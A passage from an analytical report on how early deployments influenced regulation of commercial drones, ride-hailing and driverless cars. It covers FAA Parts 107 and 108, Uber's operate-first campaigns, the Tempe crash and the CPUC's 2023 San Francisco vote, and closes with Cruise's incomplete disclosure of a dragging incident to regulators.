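| Advance notice | Written plan three days before filming | None; permission needed in controlled airspace |

A legal commentary on JD Supra (2016) observed that Part 107 "largely tracks" the exemption conditions. Cooley, the law firm that had represented Astraeus, complained in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) that the operating limits were hardly looser than those in the exemptions the FAA had already been granting case by case. The pilot requirements were much looser, however. The FAA estimated that qualifying would cost about $150, and nearly half a million people have since qualified, according to Daleo's *The Great Drone Debate* (2026).

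The test suggested earlier, that a rule repeating the details of the first deployment was probably copied from it, would be misleading here because the main details Part 107 shares with the first exemptions are older than both. The 55-pound limit came from the 2012 statute, the 400-foot limit appeared in the hobby circular of 1981, and the FAA had been considering a line-of-sight category since 2007. Astraeus had offered terms that the FAA was already known to like. Part 107 left out the details peculiar to film work, such as the closed set, the 50-knot limit and the 30-minute cap on each flight. The FAA also published its draft of Part 107 in February 2015, only five months after the first exemptions. The agency said that its experience with exemptions helped shape the final version. That experience may have reassured the FAA, but it came too late to supply the basic design.

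The operators who had flown without permission had even less influence on the terms. Part 107 forbids flying over bystanders and, in most places, above 400 feet, so Pirker's flight would still have been illegal. The FAA eventually allowed commercial drone flights, but on conditions it had worked out with the companies that had asked for permission before flying.

### Beyond the operator's sight

Under Part 107 an operator avoids other aircraft by watching the sky. This suits a photographer but not a company that wants to inspect a hundred miles of pipeline or deliver parcels across a city. The FAA can waive most of the rule's limits if an applicant can show that a flight will be safe. Companies with older exemptions could also keep flying under them, as the text in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.1 Applicability* confirms.

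Part 107 allows paid deliveries only within the operator's sight and does not cover air carriers, so some delivery companies applied for the certificates that small charter airlines hold. Google's sister company Wing and a subsidiary of the parcel company UPS each obtained one in 2019. A drone company could thus legally become an airline, although the FAA had to exempt it from rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

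The FAA also ran trials with local governments. Its first programme, from 2017 to 2020, tested different kinds of drone operation, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Its successor, BEYOND, ran from 2020 to 2025. On 27 August 2026 the FAA announced a second phase, for which it will choose eight more state, local, tribal or territorial governments. This phase will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, and will change how the FAA measures performance, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026).

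By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight. This figure comes from *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each applicant had to explain how its drones would detect and avoid other aircraft. Most relied on ADS-B, a system that finds an aircraft's position by GPS and broadcasts it by radio about once a second. A drone company that receives the signal can detect the aircraft from a few miles away.

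At one company that the GAO visited, staff in an operations centre watch nearby air traffic and direct the drones around it. Another company's drones detect aircraft by ADS-B or by sound and avoid them without human direction. Software in those drones makes a decision that Part 107 had assigned to a person with a view of the sky.

The FAA now proposes to replace individual waivers with a general rule, Part 108, which it published in draft on 7 August 2025. The draft covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds loaded and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Congress had required a draft by September 2024 and a final rule within 16 months of the draft, so the final rule is due by 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final text since 10 July. It was still under review on 3 December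 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### Which aircraft must give way

At present a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. The Part 108 draft would instead require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to the drone, unless they are arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crop-spraying plane without ADS-B, working at 200 feet, would have to move for an approaching delivery drone. A plane that did broadcast its position would keep its priority everywhere.

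The idea came from an advisory committee, which recommended in 2022 that crewed aircraft without such equipment yield to drones. FAA officials told the GAO that the committee had not accounted for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that may lawfully switch it off. These aircraft might be unable to yield. The FAA's draft adds exceptions but keeps the basic idea.

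Private pilots had not opposed commercial drones in principle. Their association, AOPA, welcomed Part 107 in *FAA releases small drone rules*, when drones had to stay out of their way. But pilots' groups interviewed by the GAO objected to drones relying on ADS-B alone to detect other aircraft. Gliders and ultralights often have no electrical system to run the equipment, and some pilots fear that the authorities would use ADS-B to enforce noise rules. The groups wanted drones to carry a second kind of sensor, such as a camera or microphone, to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

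Pilots would also have difficulty giving way to drones they cannot detect. The FAA generally bars small drones from broadcasting by ADS-B because so many of them could overload the frequency. They instead carry Remote ID beacons, which help police find a drone's operator. The FAA did not design Remote ID for pilots, and one study described to the GAO found that range varies greatly among approved beacons. A glider pilot could therefore be required to avoid a small drone while relying only on eyesight to find it.

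Drone companies answer that ADS-B is the most effective way to avoid a collision and that additional sensors have drawbacks: microphones pick up wind and traffic, aircraft are hard to tell from birds on camera, and any extra weight makes a collision more dangerous. The FAA's own solution is a cheap portable transmitter that would let any crewed aircraft keep its priority. The agency tested prototypes in 2024 and found that the signal depended on where the device sat in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. The devices are not yet approved for general use.

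If the transmitters work, the dispute becomes mostly about cost and privacy. Some commenters on the draft went further and wanted every low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast its position, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. In January 2026 regulators reopened the comment period for the FAA's Part 108 draft, formally titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, to ask for more views on transmitters and right of way.

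A few weeks later, the GAO reported that the FAA wants all aircraft to share their location eventually but had not set out who would do what, or by when. The FAA expects the first parts of such a system in about 2035. The GAO recommended specific actions and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. On the present timetable, the duty to give way could take effect years before the system that would show pilots where the drones are.

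### Evidence or constituency

Exemptions and waivers can influence a later rule by showing what is safe or by building support for it. The FAA has learned a good deal from those it granted for flights beyond the operator's sight. In North Texas, several delivery companies fly in the same area, often under waivers, and share their flight plans to keep their drones apart. The FAA wrote in the Part 108 draft that this had shown the industry could run much of a drone traffic system itself, which the agency could hardly have learned without real flights.

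The waivers provide much less evidence about right of way, so the early flights support that change less than any other part of the draft. Most of the waivers rely on ADS-B receivers, which cannot detect an aircraft that is not transmitting. Since Part 107 requires the drone to yield, flights under it offer little evidence of how well a crewed aircraft could yield instead. A count of 1,000 waivers also does not show how many hours the drones flew or how often they met a plane without a transmitter.

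The drone industry also has strong reasons to want this part, since it would spare drones the weight and expense of extra sensors. The exemptions helped to organise that industry. Estate agents, press photographers and aerospace companies all wrote to support Astraeus's application, and 50 of the 86 comments were in favour. The FAA has since forecast that the commercial fleet would pass one million drones by the end of 2025. If the final rule keeps the change without new evidence that pilots can find and avoid drones, the industry's influence will explain that decision better than its safety record will.

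But Congress ordered the sky opened to drones in 2012, before the FAA had exempted anyone under Section 333, so the constituency did not create that policy. Nor has the industry, though large, been able to make the FAA move faster. Ten years after Part 107, a company still needs individual permission to fly beyond its operator's sight, and the FAA published the Part 108 draft almost a year late. Because the FAA had established its authority early, it never had to accept the early flights as a fait accompli and could keep operators to small, reversible steps, much as Collingridge advised.

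Since the end of 2020, European Union rules have sorted drone flights by risk, whether or not they are commercial. Flights in the lowest-risk category, *open*, need no prior permission if the drone weighs under 25 kilograms and stays within the operator's sight and below 120 metres. The *specific* category covers riskier flights, including most beyond the operator's sight, and usually requires the operator to submit a risk assessment and obtain authorisation. Flights in the *certified* category, such as those carrying passengers, are regulated much like ordinary aviation.

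Europe's limits for the open category are almost identical to those of Part 107, although Europe did not reach them through Section 333 exemptions. This supports the view that the first film crews had little influence on the American limits, but European regulators could also have copied Part 107. The two systems differ more on right of way. European governments can designate zones for managed drone traffic, where crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must make their position electronically visible. The American draft lets pilots choose whether to do this, but those who don't lose priority over drones.

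## Ride-hailing and the strategy of operating before the law allows it, 2010 to 2018

Scholars used ride-hailing to develop the theory that a company can force regulators to act by operating before the law allows it. This makes ride-hailing relevant to machine autonomy, even though every car in this period had a human driver. The companies also repeated the tactic in city after city, which allows a rough estimate of how often it works.

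Uber started in San Francisco with licensed limousine drivers, who took bookings through its app between other jobs. Its rivals Lyft and Sidecar then let people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars. According to *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang, 2024), Uber at first lobbied local governments to prosecute them, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber soon launched the same kind of service and began arguing, as Lyft did, that it only connected drivers with passengers and that taxi rules did not apply. Those rules were expensive to follow. Many cities capped the number of taxis by requiring each to hold a permit called a medallion, which sold for more than $1 million in New York in 2013.

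### Regulatory entrepreneurship

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies whose business plans rely heavily on getting the law changed. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, but Uber needed a change in the law to keep its existing business.

A draft of the article, Barry and Pollman (2016), describes the tactics in detail. The company begins in a legal grey area, where it can argue that taxi rules written before smartphones cannot have been meant to cover an app. The argument doesn't have to be right, as long as the company can keep operating until the dispute is settled. Uber reportedly ignored a demand from San Francisco's transit regulators to stop, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines.

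The company then tries to grow "too big to ban". Uber cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and paid its drivers the difference. This gained it customers who would complain if a politician took the service away.

Uber also turned those customers into campaigners. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping its growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to the app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car and linked to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. When a Virginia agency ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible and hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the agency to leave Uber's drivers alone.

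Pollman and Barry expect this strategy to work best when a business can add users quickly and cheaply and reach them often. It helps if the users include both affluent people, whose views tend to move American policy, and people of modest means, whose stories win sympathy. The penalty must also be small enough to risk. Payment companies have been more cautious because running an unlicensed money-transfer business can lead to prison in some states.

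City and state rules are easier to change than national ones, because a campaign costs less and a company can lose in one place and still win in others. The strategy also requires that politicians, rather than judges, make the decision. The file-sharing service Napster gained users while record companies were suing it, but federal judges applied national copyright law and the company went bankrupt.

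Barry and Pollman see benefits in the strategy. Limits on taxis greatly benefited a small industry and harmed each passenger only slightly, so passengers had never organised against them. New York had added about 1,000 taxi medallions in 75 years, while Uber put almost 12,000 more cars on the city's streets in four years. But users' support is poor evidence that the law should change if the harm falls on other people or if users misjudge the risk to themselves. Companies also seek laws that suit them. Uber often pressed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted. Tesla, which wanted to sell cars without dealers, won an exception in New Jersey that covered essentially no other carmaker.

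### How often cities gave way

In *Uber Über Regulation?*, Tzur (2019) compared how the 40 largest cities in the United States responded to ride-hailing. Regulators approved it in 31 of them and rarely enforced the law harshly, even while the companies were operating illegally. Tzur was testing the theory that organised interests determine regulation, which predicts that the taxi owners would win. Existing interest groups somewhat reduced acceptance, but regulators usually preferred the newcomers. Tzur argues that this happened because the companies organised passengers who would not have organised themselves.

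This approval rate is the closest thing to a base rate for the strategy, but the 40 cases were not independent. The same few companies ran similar campaigns everywhere, and a city was in a weaker position once its neighbours had given way. Portland's mayor complained that Uber had set up in the suburbs and "surrounded us". The rate also doesn't show the terms on which cities approved.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes how Uber disregarded taxi rules rather than first getting them repealed. Cities and states then wrote separate rules for Uber, so two sets of rules covered much the same service. Uber largely prevailed in both city halls and state legislatures. Passengers and drivers had no independent power and relied on Uber or the taxi industry to represent them, and drivers gained less from this than passengers did. Drivers' employment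 claims went to court instead, where they had not succeeded by 2018.

Kang's account of Miami-Dade County suggests how much Uber's strategy depended on customers' support. The county required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead. Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road there anyway. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers, the chair withdrew the bill within days, and by May the county had legalised ride-hailing.

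In Austin, Texas, fewer residents relied on the apps. That same month, voters there decided by 56 to 44 per cent against Uber and Lyft, which wanted to avoid fingerprint checks on drivers. Both companies left, and smaller ones that accepted the city's rules replaced them. Uber and Lyft escaped the checks only when the state legislature overrode the city.

The two votes are not directly comparable, because Miami was deciding whether Uber could operate at all and Austin was deciding on one condition. They do suggest that popularity does more to keep a service operating than to secure the terms the company prefers. New York's later action is consistent with this. In August 2018, three years after Uber had defeated the mayor's cap, the city council approved limits on the number of ride-hailing vehicles and rules on drivers' pay, according to Chauffeur Driven's *A World Tour of For-Hire and TNC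 Regulation*. By then, many other cities that had done little to obstruct Uber were also trying to restrict it, as Cohen (2018) observed.

Ride-hailing shows a deployment changing regulators' minds more clearly than share trading or drones do. The SEC had favoured electronic markets from the start, and the FAA had planned for small drones before it exempted anyone. But several cities and states had ordered the ride-hailing companies to stop, then reversed themselves once the companies had customers.

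### Why UberPop failed in the Netherlands

The Dutch government did not give way to Uber. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) reconstructs the case from newspaper coverage and interviews, including one with the minister formerly responsible for taxis. Uber introduced UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, in July 2014. Licensed drivers needed a permit and a diploma, and their cars had to meet official requirements, so UberPop could undercut them. Some licensed drivers turned violent towards UberPop drivers in the street.

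Uber said openly that it meant to change the rules, and it lobbied members of the Dutch parliament. The government published an amended taxi law in May 2015 that did not legalise UberPop, and an official evaluation concluded that legalising it was undesirable. Uber closed the service in November 2015 and continued to operate in the country with licensed drivers only.

Pelzer and colleagues partly attribute the failure to the kind of support Uber had. Its users backed it out of self-interest. The researchers call this pragmatic legitimacy and distinguish it from a moral judgement that an activity is right. Uber found it hard to turn its users' support into new law in an industry with well-established rules.

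The study also blames Uber's campaign. Uber used five strategies: framing the issue, explaining how the new service would work, finding allies, lobbying and negotiating. Earlier research had suggested that a company should set out a convincing vision before recruiting allies and bargaining. Uber instead pursued all five strategies at once, and the taxi lobby exploited the resulting incoherence, according to a summary of the study, Sharing Cities Alliance's *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*.

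A more orderly campaign might also have failed. Uber was fighting a national law, which Pollman and Barry considered the harder kind to change, and it failed to legalise UberPop in other European countries as well. The outcome resembles the end of naked access in share trading, where the regulator banned one practice and the firms stayed in business by complying.

Pelzer and colleagues chose a failure partly because earlier research had favoured successes. That bias is hard to avoid because companies that gave up at the first warning letter, or whose investors would not pay for a legal fight, leave little trace. Scholars study Uber because it grew, and even the failures they cite, such as Napster, were famous before they failed. Tzur's sample avoids part of the problem by including the largest cities regardless of what they decided, but it follows only companies that had survived long enough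 to reach those cities. The 77.5 per cent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a new company planning to operate first and seek permission later.

### Lawbreaking as a referendum

Kang defends the strategy on democratic grounds. He argues that people cannot judge a service they have never tried, and that regulators deny them the chance when they enforce an old rule at once. A company that starts anyway gives the public some experience of the service and forces officials to decide in front of voters. Kang borrows the idea from Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal's book *Property Outlaws*, which argues that squatters and civil rights protesters exposed injustices in property law by breaking it. He concedes that Uber was no underdog and had no comparable moral purpose.

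On this view, the company can also lose. The rental firms Bird and Lime copied Uber's methods and left electric scooters on pavements in many American cities, but the scooters annoyed pedestrians, and cities restricted them with little backlash. Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, lost support in New York as residents came to blame it for higher rents and noisy visitors.

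Critics reply that Uber used its money to sway public opinion. It subsidised the fares that made it popular and then wrote the messages its customers saw. Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* (2016) argued that money had eased Uber's expansion in every case it examined. Edelman, in *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process*, accused the company of giving users incomplete information to provoke an immediate response. He added that the eight boxes of supposed petitions Uber delivered to St Louis regulators in 2015 held only bottles of water. Officials may also give in for reasons unrelated to the service. According to Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, officials in Washington, D.C., worried less about how to regulate Uber than about whether any regulation would make the city look hostile to technology.

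Kang's argument is most convincing when a rule mainly protects established firms and users can see what they gain without it. Passengers learn within minutes whether a car comes promptly, but they learn much less about whether the driver's insurance would cover a serious crash. People who never use the app have no part in its petitions.

Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, think the quarrel over Uber's motives is partly irrelevant, because regulators write rules for a certain kind of business and a new kind will fit them badly even if its owners mean no harm. A fire inspector can arrange a visit with the staff of a 500-room hotel more easily than with someone who rents out a spare bedroom for ten days a year. Regulators can block the new business, exempt it, apply the old rules or write new ones.

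Biber and colleagues argue that the choice should favour neither newcomers nor established firms unless the public interest requires it. They say regulators should then consider whether to compensate those who had relied on the old rules. Wyman (2017), in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, similarly concludes that cities should set standards for app-based and traditional taxis together because one can replace the other. By that standard, many American governments gave Uber more than it needed, since they could have let it in without leaving taxis under heavier rules.

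### What carries over to machines

Software that acts for people meets several of Pollman and Barry's conditions. A company can add users at little cost and reach them through the product, and people who rely on an AI agent for errands will probably resent losing it. Companies can also reuse Uber's legal argument. Uber called itself a broker between passengers and independent drivers, and Robinhood similarly called its customers' trading agents third-party tools that it did not control.

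But Uber's drivers were also a source of political support. They filled public hearings and appeared in its advertisements as people supporting their families. A machine that replaces drivers has no such workforce to defend it, and according to the 2016 draft, fear of job losses was already causing trouble for Google's self-driving cars.

A machine's failures also reflect more directly on its maker. When a ride-hailing driver causes a crash, the company can blame that driver and keep the others working. A software fault may be present in every copy, so a single accident can cast doubt on the whole fleet. A government can then suspend the entire fleet, as Arizona did with Uber's self-driving tests in 2018. Injured people can also sue, and Kang stresses that popularity with voters does little to protect a company from private lawsuits.

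Operating before the law allows it is also harder when a product needs approval before its first use. Uber's drivers already had cars that were legal on the road, and an inspector could not easily tell a paid trip from a lift for a friend. A company that needs a certificate before it sells an aircraft or a medical device can much less plausibly claim that the law is unclear, and customers may refuse to buy an uncertified product. Drone photographers did fly without permission, but they faced a single national regulator, the FAA, and had no mass of users to defend them. The FAA set the terms on which they could eventually work.

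## Driverless cars on public roads, 2009 to 2023

Google began testing automated cars on California's roads in 2009, when no American state had a law about them. It announced the project in October 2010, after the cars had covered 140,000 miles. Guynn (*Google is testing self-driving cars*, 2010) reported that the cars had driven down San Francisco's Lombard Street and along the Pacific Coast Highway, with software engineers on board who could take over. According to Templeton (*Google Robocars*), California officials told the New York Times that the supervised tests were legal.

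The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith later argued that a computer could probably drive lawfully anywhere in the country, even without a person controlling it in real time. *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014) starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. But according to Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith accepted that a state hostile to automated driving could interpret its existing laws as prohibiting it. A company planning to spend billions therefore had reason to want a statute even if no existing law forbade its cars.

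Google got its first driverless car law in Nevada. David Goldwater, a former Google lobbyist, said the company went there after regulatory trouble in California, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*. The bill passed in 2011 by 36 votes to 6 in one chamber and 20 to 1 in the other. The law ordered Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for driverless cars. In *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, Calo (2011) knew of no law that prohibited such cars but thought this was the first to sanction them officially. A separate act let people text in a self-driving car by treating them as not operating it.

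California passed its own law in 2012. It gave the state's DMV until January 2015 to write rules and required a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). Smith saw Nevada's law as a stepping stone for Google to test in California. Both states had approved, with conditions, what Google was already doing. Google kept a driver ready to take over before California required one, although any cautious regulator would probably have thought of that rule.

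The states had little independent evidence about the cars. By September 2014 Google's fleet had driven more than a million kilometres, but officials had tested a car on open roads only once, in Nevada in May 2012, on a route Google chose, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*.

### Who regulates a car without a driver

American law divides authority over cars between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicle equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet the standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's approval, though NHTSA can test them later and order a recall. States license drivers and decide who may use the roads. Driving software is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job,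 so each level of government could leave regulating it to the other.

No federal standard covered driving software. Uber fitted its own driving system to Volvo cars and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while that system was driving. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this broke no federal standard because none required emergency braking.

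In February 2016 NHTSA told Google that a car's computer could count as the driver under federal rules. At the time, California was proposing to require a steering wheel and a licensed driver in every self-driving car, according to Fortune (2016). NHTSA also published guidance asking developers to voluntarily submit assessments of their own safety, but it published no evaluation of them. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, although 62 developers held permits to test in California.

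A year later NHTSA suggested that performance standards might still be premature, because a standard written too early could measure the wrong thing. *California Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Permit* (Lent and Dailey, 2021) describes this reasoning, which is the prediction side of Collingridge's dilemma. In 2021, however, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes.

Cities had the least power over driverless cars, although the cars used their streets. A 2017 Nevada law barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on autonomous vehicles, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017). In California, cities could enforce traffic law but could not decide how many driverless taxis operated or where.

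### California's permits

California built the most detailed regulatory system. In 2014 the DMV adopted rules for testing with a driver, and in April 2018 it extended them to cars with nobody inside. A company that wanted to carry passengers also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and ride-hailing firms. The CPUC at first allowed only free rides, then added a programme for paid ones in November 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco*.

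| Permit | Main requirements | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver, 2014 | Trained driver in control or actively monitoring; earlier tests in controlled conditions; no fares | Crashes; yearly count of disengagements |
| DMV testing without a driver, 2018 | Continuous remote monitoring; earlier tests that closely simulated the intended roads and conditions | Crashes; yearly count of disengagements |
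| DMV deployment, 2018 | DMV approval of the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself | Safety defects |
| CPUC pilot, 2018 | DMV testing permit; for driverless cars, a link between passengers and remote staff; no fares | Quarterly data on trips |
| CPUC deployment, 2020 | DMV deployment permit, then 30 days on California roads; for driverless cars, a passenger safety plan and passengers' consent; fares allowed | Quarterly data on trips |

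A *disengagement* occurs when the test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Critics told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that counting disengagements could encourage developers to let the software continue when it should stop, since that would lower their count. The California Public Utilities Commission's passenger safety plan covered matters such as how riders would find the right car, contact staff and get help if someone threatened them.

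Approval at the last stages of this permit system depended more on paperwork than on performance. When the CPUC created its deployment programme, it declined to set safety targets, preferring to collect data and reconsider once the industry had matured. It left the DMV to judge how well the cars drove.

California's DMV issued its first deployment permit in December 2020 to Nuro, a delivery company. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began carrying members of the public in San Francisco without a driver in February 2022. That June it received permission to charge fares, but only in part of the city and between 10 pm and 6 am.

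Companies tolerated California's rules even though Arizona let them decide where to drive and when to remove the driver. Smith attributed this, in Route Fifty's *Driverless Vehicles Are Finally Hitting City Streets*, to the companies having their investors, key employees and tens of millions of potential customers in California.

### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco without a DMV permit, using self-driving Volvos with an operator in the driver's seat. According to KQED, Uber argued that the cars did not meet California's definition of autonomous vehicles because they still needed an operator.

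The California DMV told Uber to stop. After a week it revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying it should never have issued them because the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Twenty other manufacturers were already testing in the state with permits, and Uber could have obtained one within 72 hours (The Drive, *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*).

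The strategy Uber had used in ride-hailing failed here for practical reasons. With 16 cars on the road for one week, Uber could not win users who would protest on its behalf. The DMV could also identify every car and cancel its registration. Uber's legal argument was also weak, because its rivals' cars had drivers behind the wheel too, and those companies had obtained permits. In March 2017 Uber obtained the California permit it had said it did not need.

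By then it had also moved cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. His executive order of August 2015 allowed companies to test and operate automated vehicles without having to apply. The vehicles could run with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct them if necessary.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars, travelling at about 45 mph, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. The software never predicted her path correctly, partly because it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, too late to avoid her within its braking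 limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Bruce Landsberg, an NTSB board member, noted that she had glanced at the phone 23 times in the last three minutes and had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble. Like the air-defence crews described earlier, she had to watch a machine that almost never required intervention. Uber had made this harder by removing a second operator from its cars, and it rarely checked its video recordings of operators.

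The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Criminal responsibility thus fell on the human supervisor, although the investigators thought the company had created the conditions for her to fail.

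Uber's crash in Tempe affected the states differently. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later but did not change the state's rules. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that other developers could still test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber had also been testing, had no testing guidance before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the document. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 mph with an operator needed either two people in the front seats or one with enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers in the state did so. California's rules for driverless testing took effect two weeks after the crash, but the state had approved them beforehand.

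Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and Volvo's emergency braking available. It sold its self-driving business in 2020.

### The San Francisco vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo, formerly Google's project, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Both companies could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city, day and night (CPUC, 2023). Refusing would have limited the companies' income, and probably their growth, but would not have taken their cars off the streets.

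The city opposed both applications. Its transport agency had logged nearly 600 incidents involving autonomous vehicles since spring 2022 and believed these were only a fraction of the total, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis get the green light on 24/7 service in San Francisco* (2023). In its written protest to the CPUC, the city counted 92 unplanned stops reported through emergency calls between late May and December 2022, most involving Cruise. Some of Cruise's cars had blocked buses and trams, and others had obstructed a fire engine or run over a fire hose.

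San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to keep driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in fixed steps. Building on this request, the city later proposed permits in five stages.

The commission said that the incidents were concerning but approved both requests without restricting areas or hours or capping the fleets, partly for procedural reasons. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which dealt with Cruise, the 2020 decision had not made a permit depend on past performance, and an objection to one application could not reopen that decision. The DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars drove safely and had already approved them for the whole city.

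The commission also described the city's reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. The city had calculated that both companies' cars were involved in more injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but its data covered only about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo. The commission objected that the city had extrapolated from this data to 100 million miles and compared the result with a national average, without allowing for the difference between city streets and other roads.

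The city's crash count was also open to question. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) reprints Waymo's accounts to NHTSA of the two collisions that seem to underlie the city's estimate for Waymo cars. In one, another driver hit a stationary Waymo car from behind. In the other, by Waymo's account, its car touched nothing. Neither company had reported an injury in its driverless passenger service.

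These criticisms of the city's statistics were largely fair, but they applied equally to any claim that the cars were safe. John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted in favour, said that they did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. With so little known, the result depended on who had the burden of proof, and the 2020 decision had put it on the objectors. That burden was difficult to meet because the companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they reported, leaving the city with only redacted versions, and the CPUC did not yet require them to report unplanned stops. The CPUC had begun work on better reporting rules in May but did not wait for them before voting.

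The commission gave a similar reason for refusing an environmental review of Waymo's service. It said the review would need data that the service would generate. Learning from use is a reasonable argument when a regulator starts small and can easily reverse its decision, but it is a weaker argument for removing the limits on hours, area and fares together.

The dissenting commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars away from emergency scenes before the commission voted. Mission Local reported that she asked her colleagues to postpone the vote until 1 November. Reynolds, who had been a lawyer at Cruise from 2019 to 2021, did not recuse himself.

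Cruise's request also attracted 39 letters of support and Waymo's 38, from groups including organisations of blind and disabled people, chambers of commerce and technology lobbies. Many of these groups cited benefits they expected from the service, so they did not yet depend on it the way Uber's customers had. Transport Topics reported that the commission had postponed votes in June and July because of opposition.

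On the evening after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stalled and blocked traffic in the North Beach district. On 16 August the city's transport agency (SFMTA, 2023) and other city bodies asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's new permission while it considered their objections. The next night a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, eight days after the CPUC had declined to limit fleet sizes. The request involved little formal procedure, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

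### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It drove about 20 feet further, at up to about 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

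A human driver caused the first collision, and few drivers could have avoided the second. But most people would have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. Regulators therefore most needed to know about the last 20 feet, which the car drove with the person underneath it.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the company had shown them a video that ended when the car first stopped and had not mentioned that it moved again. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. Staff had chosen to rely on the video and did not describe the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude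 to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

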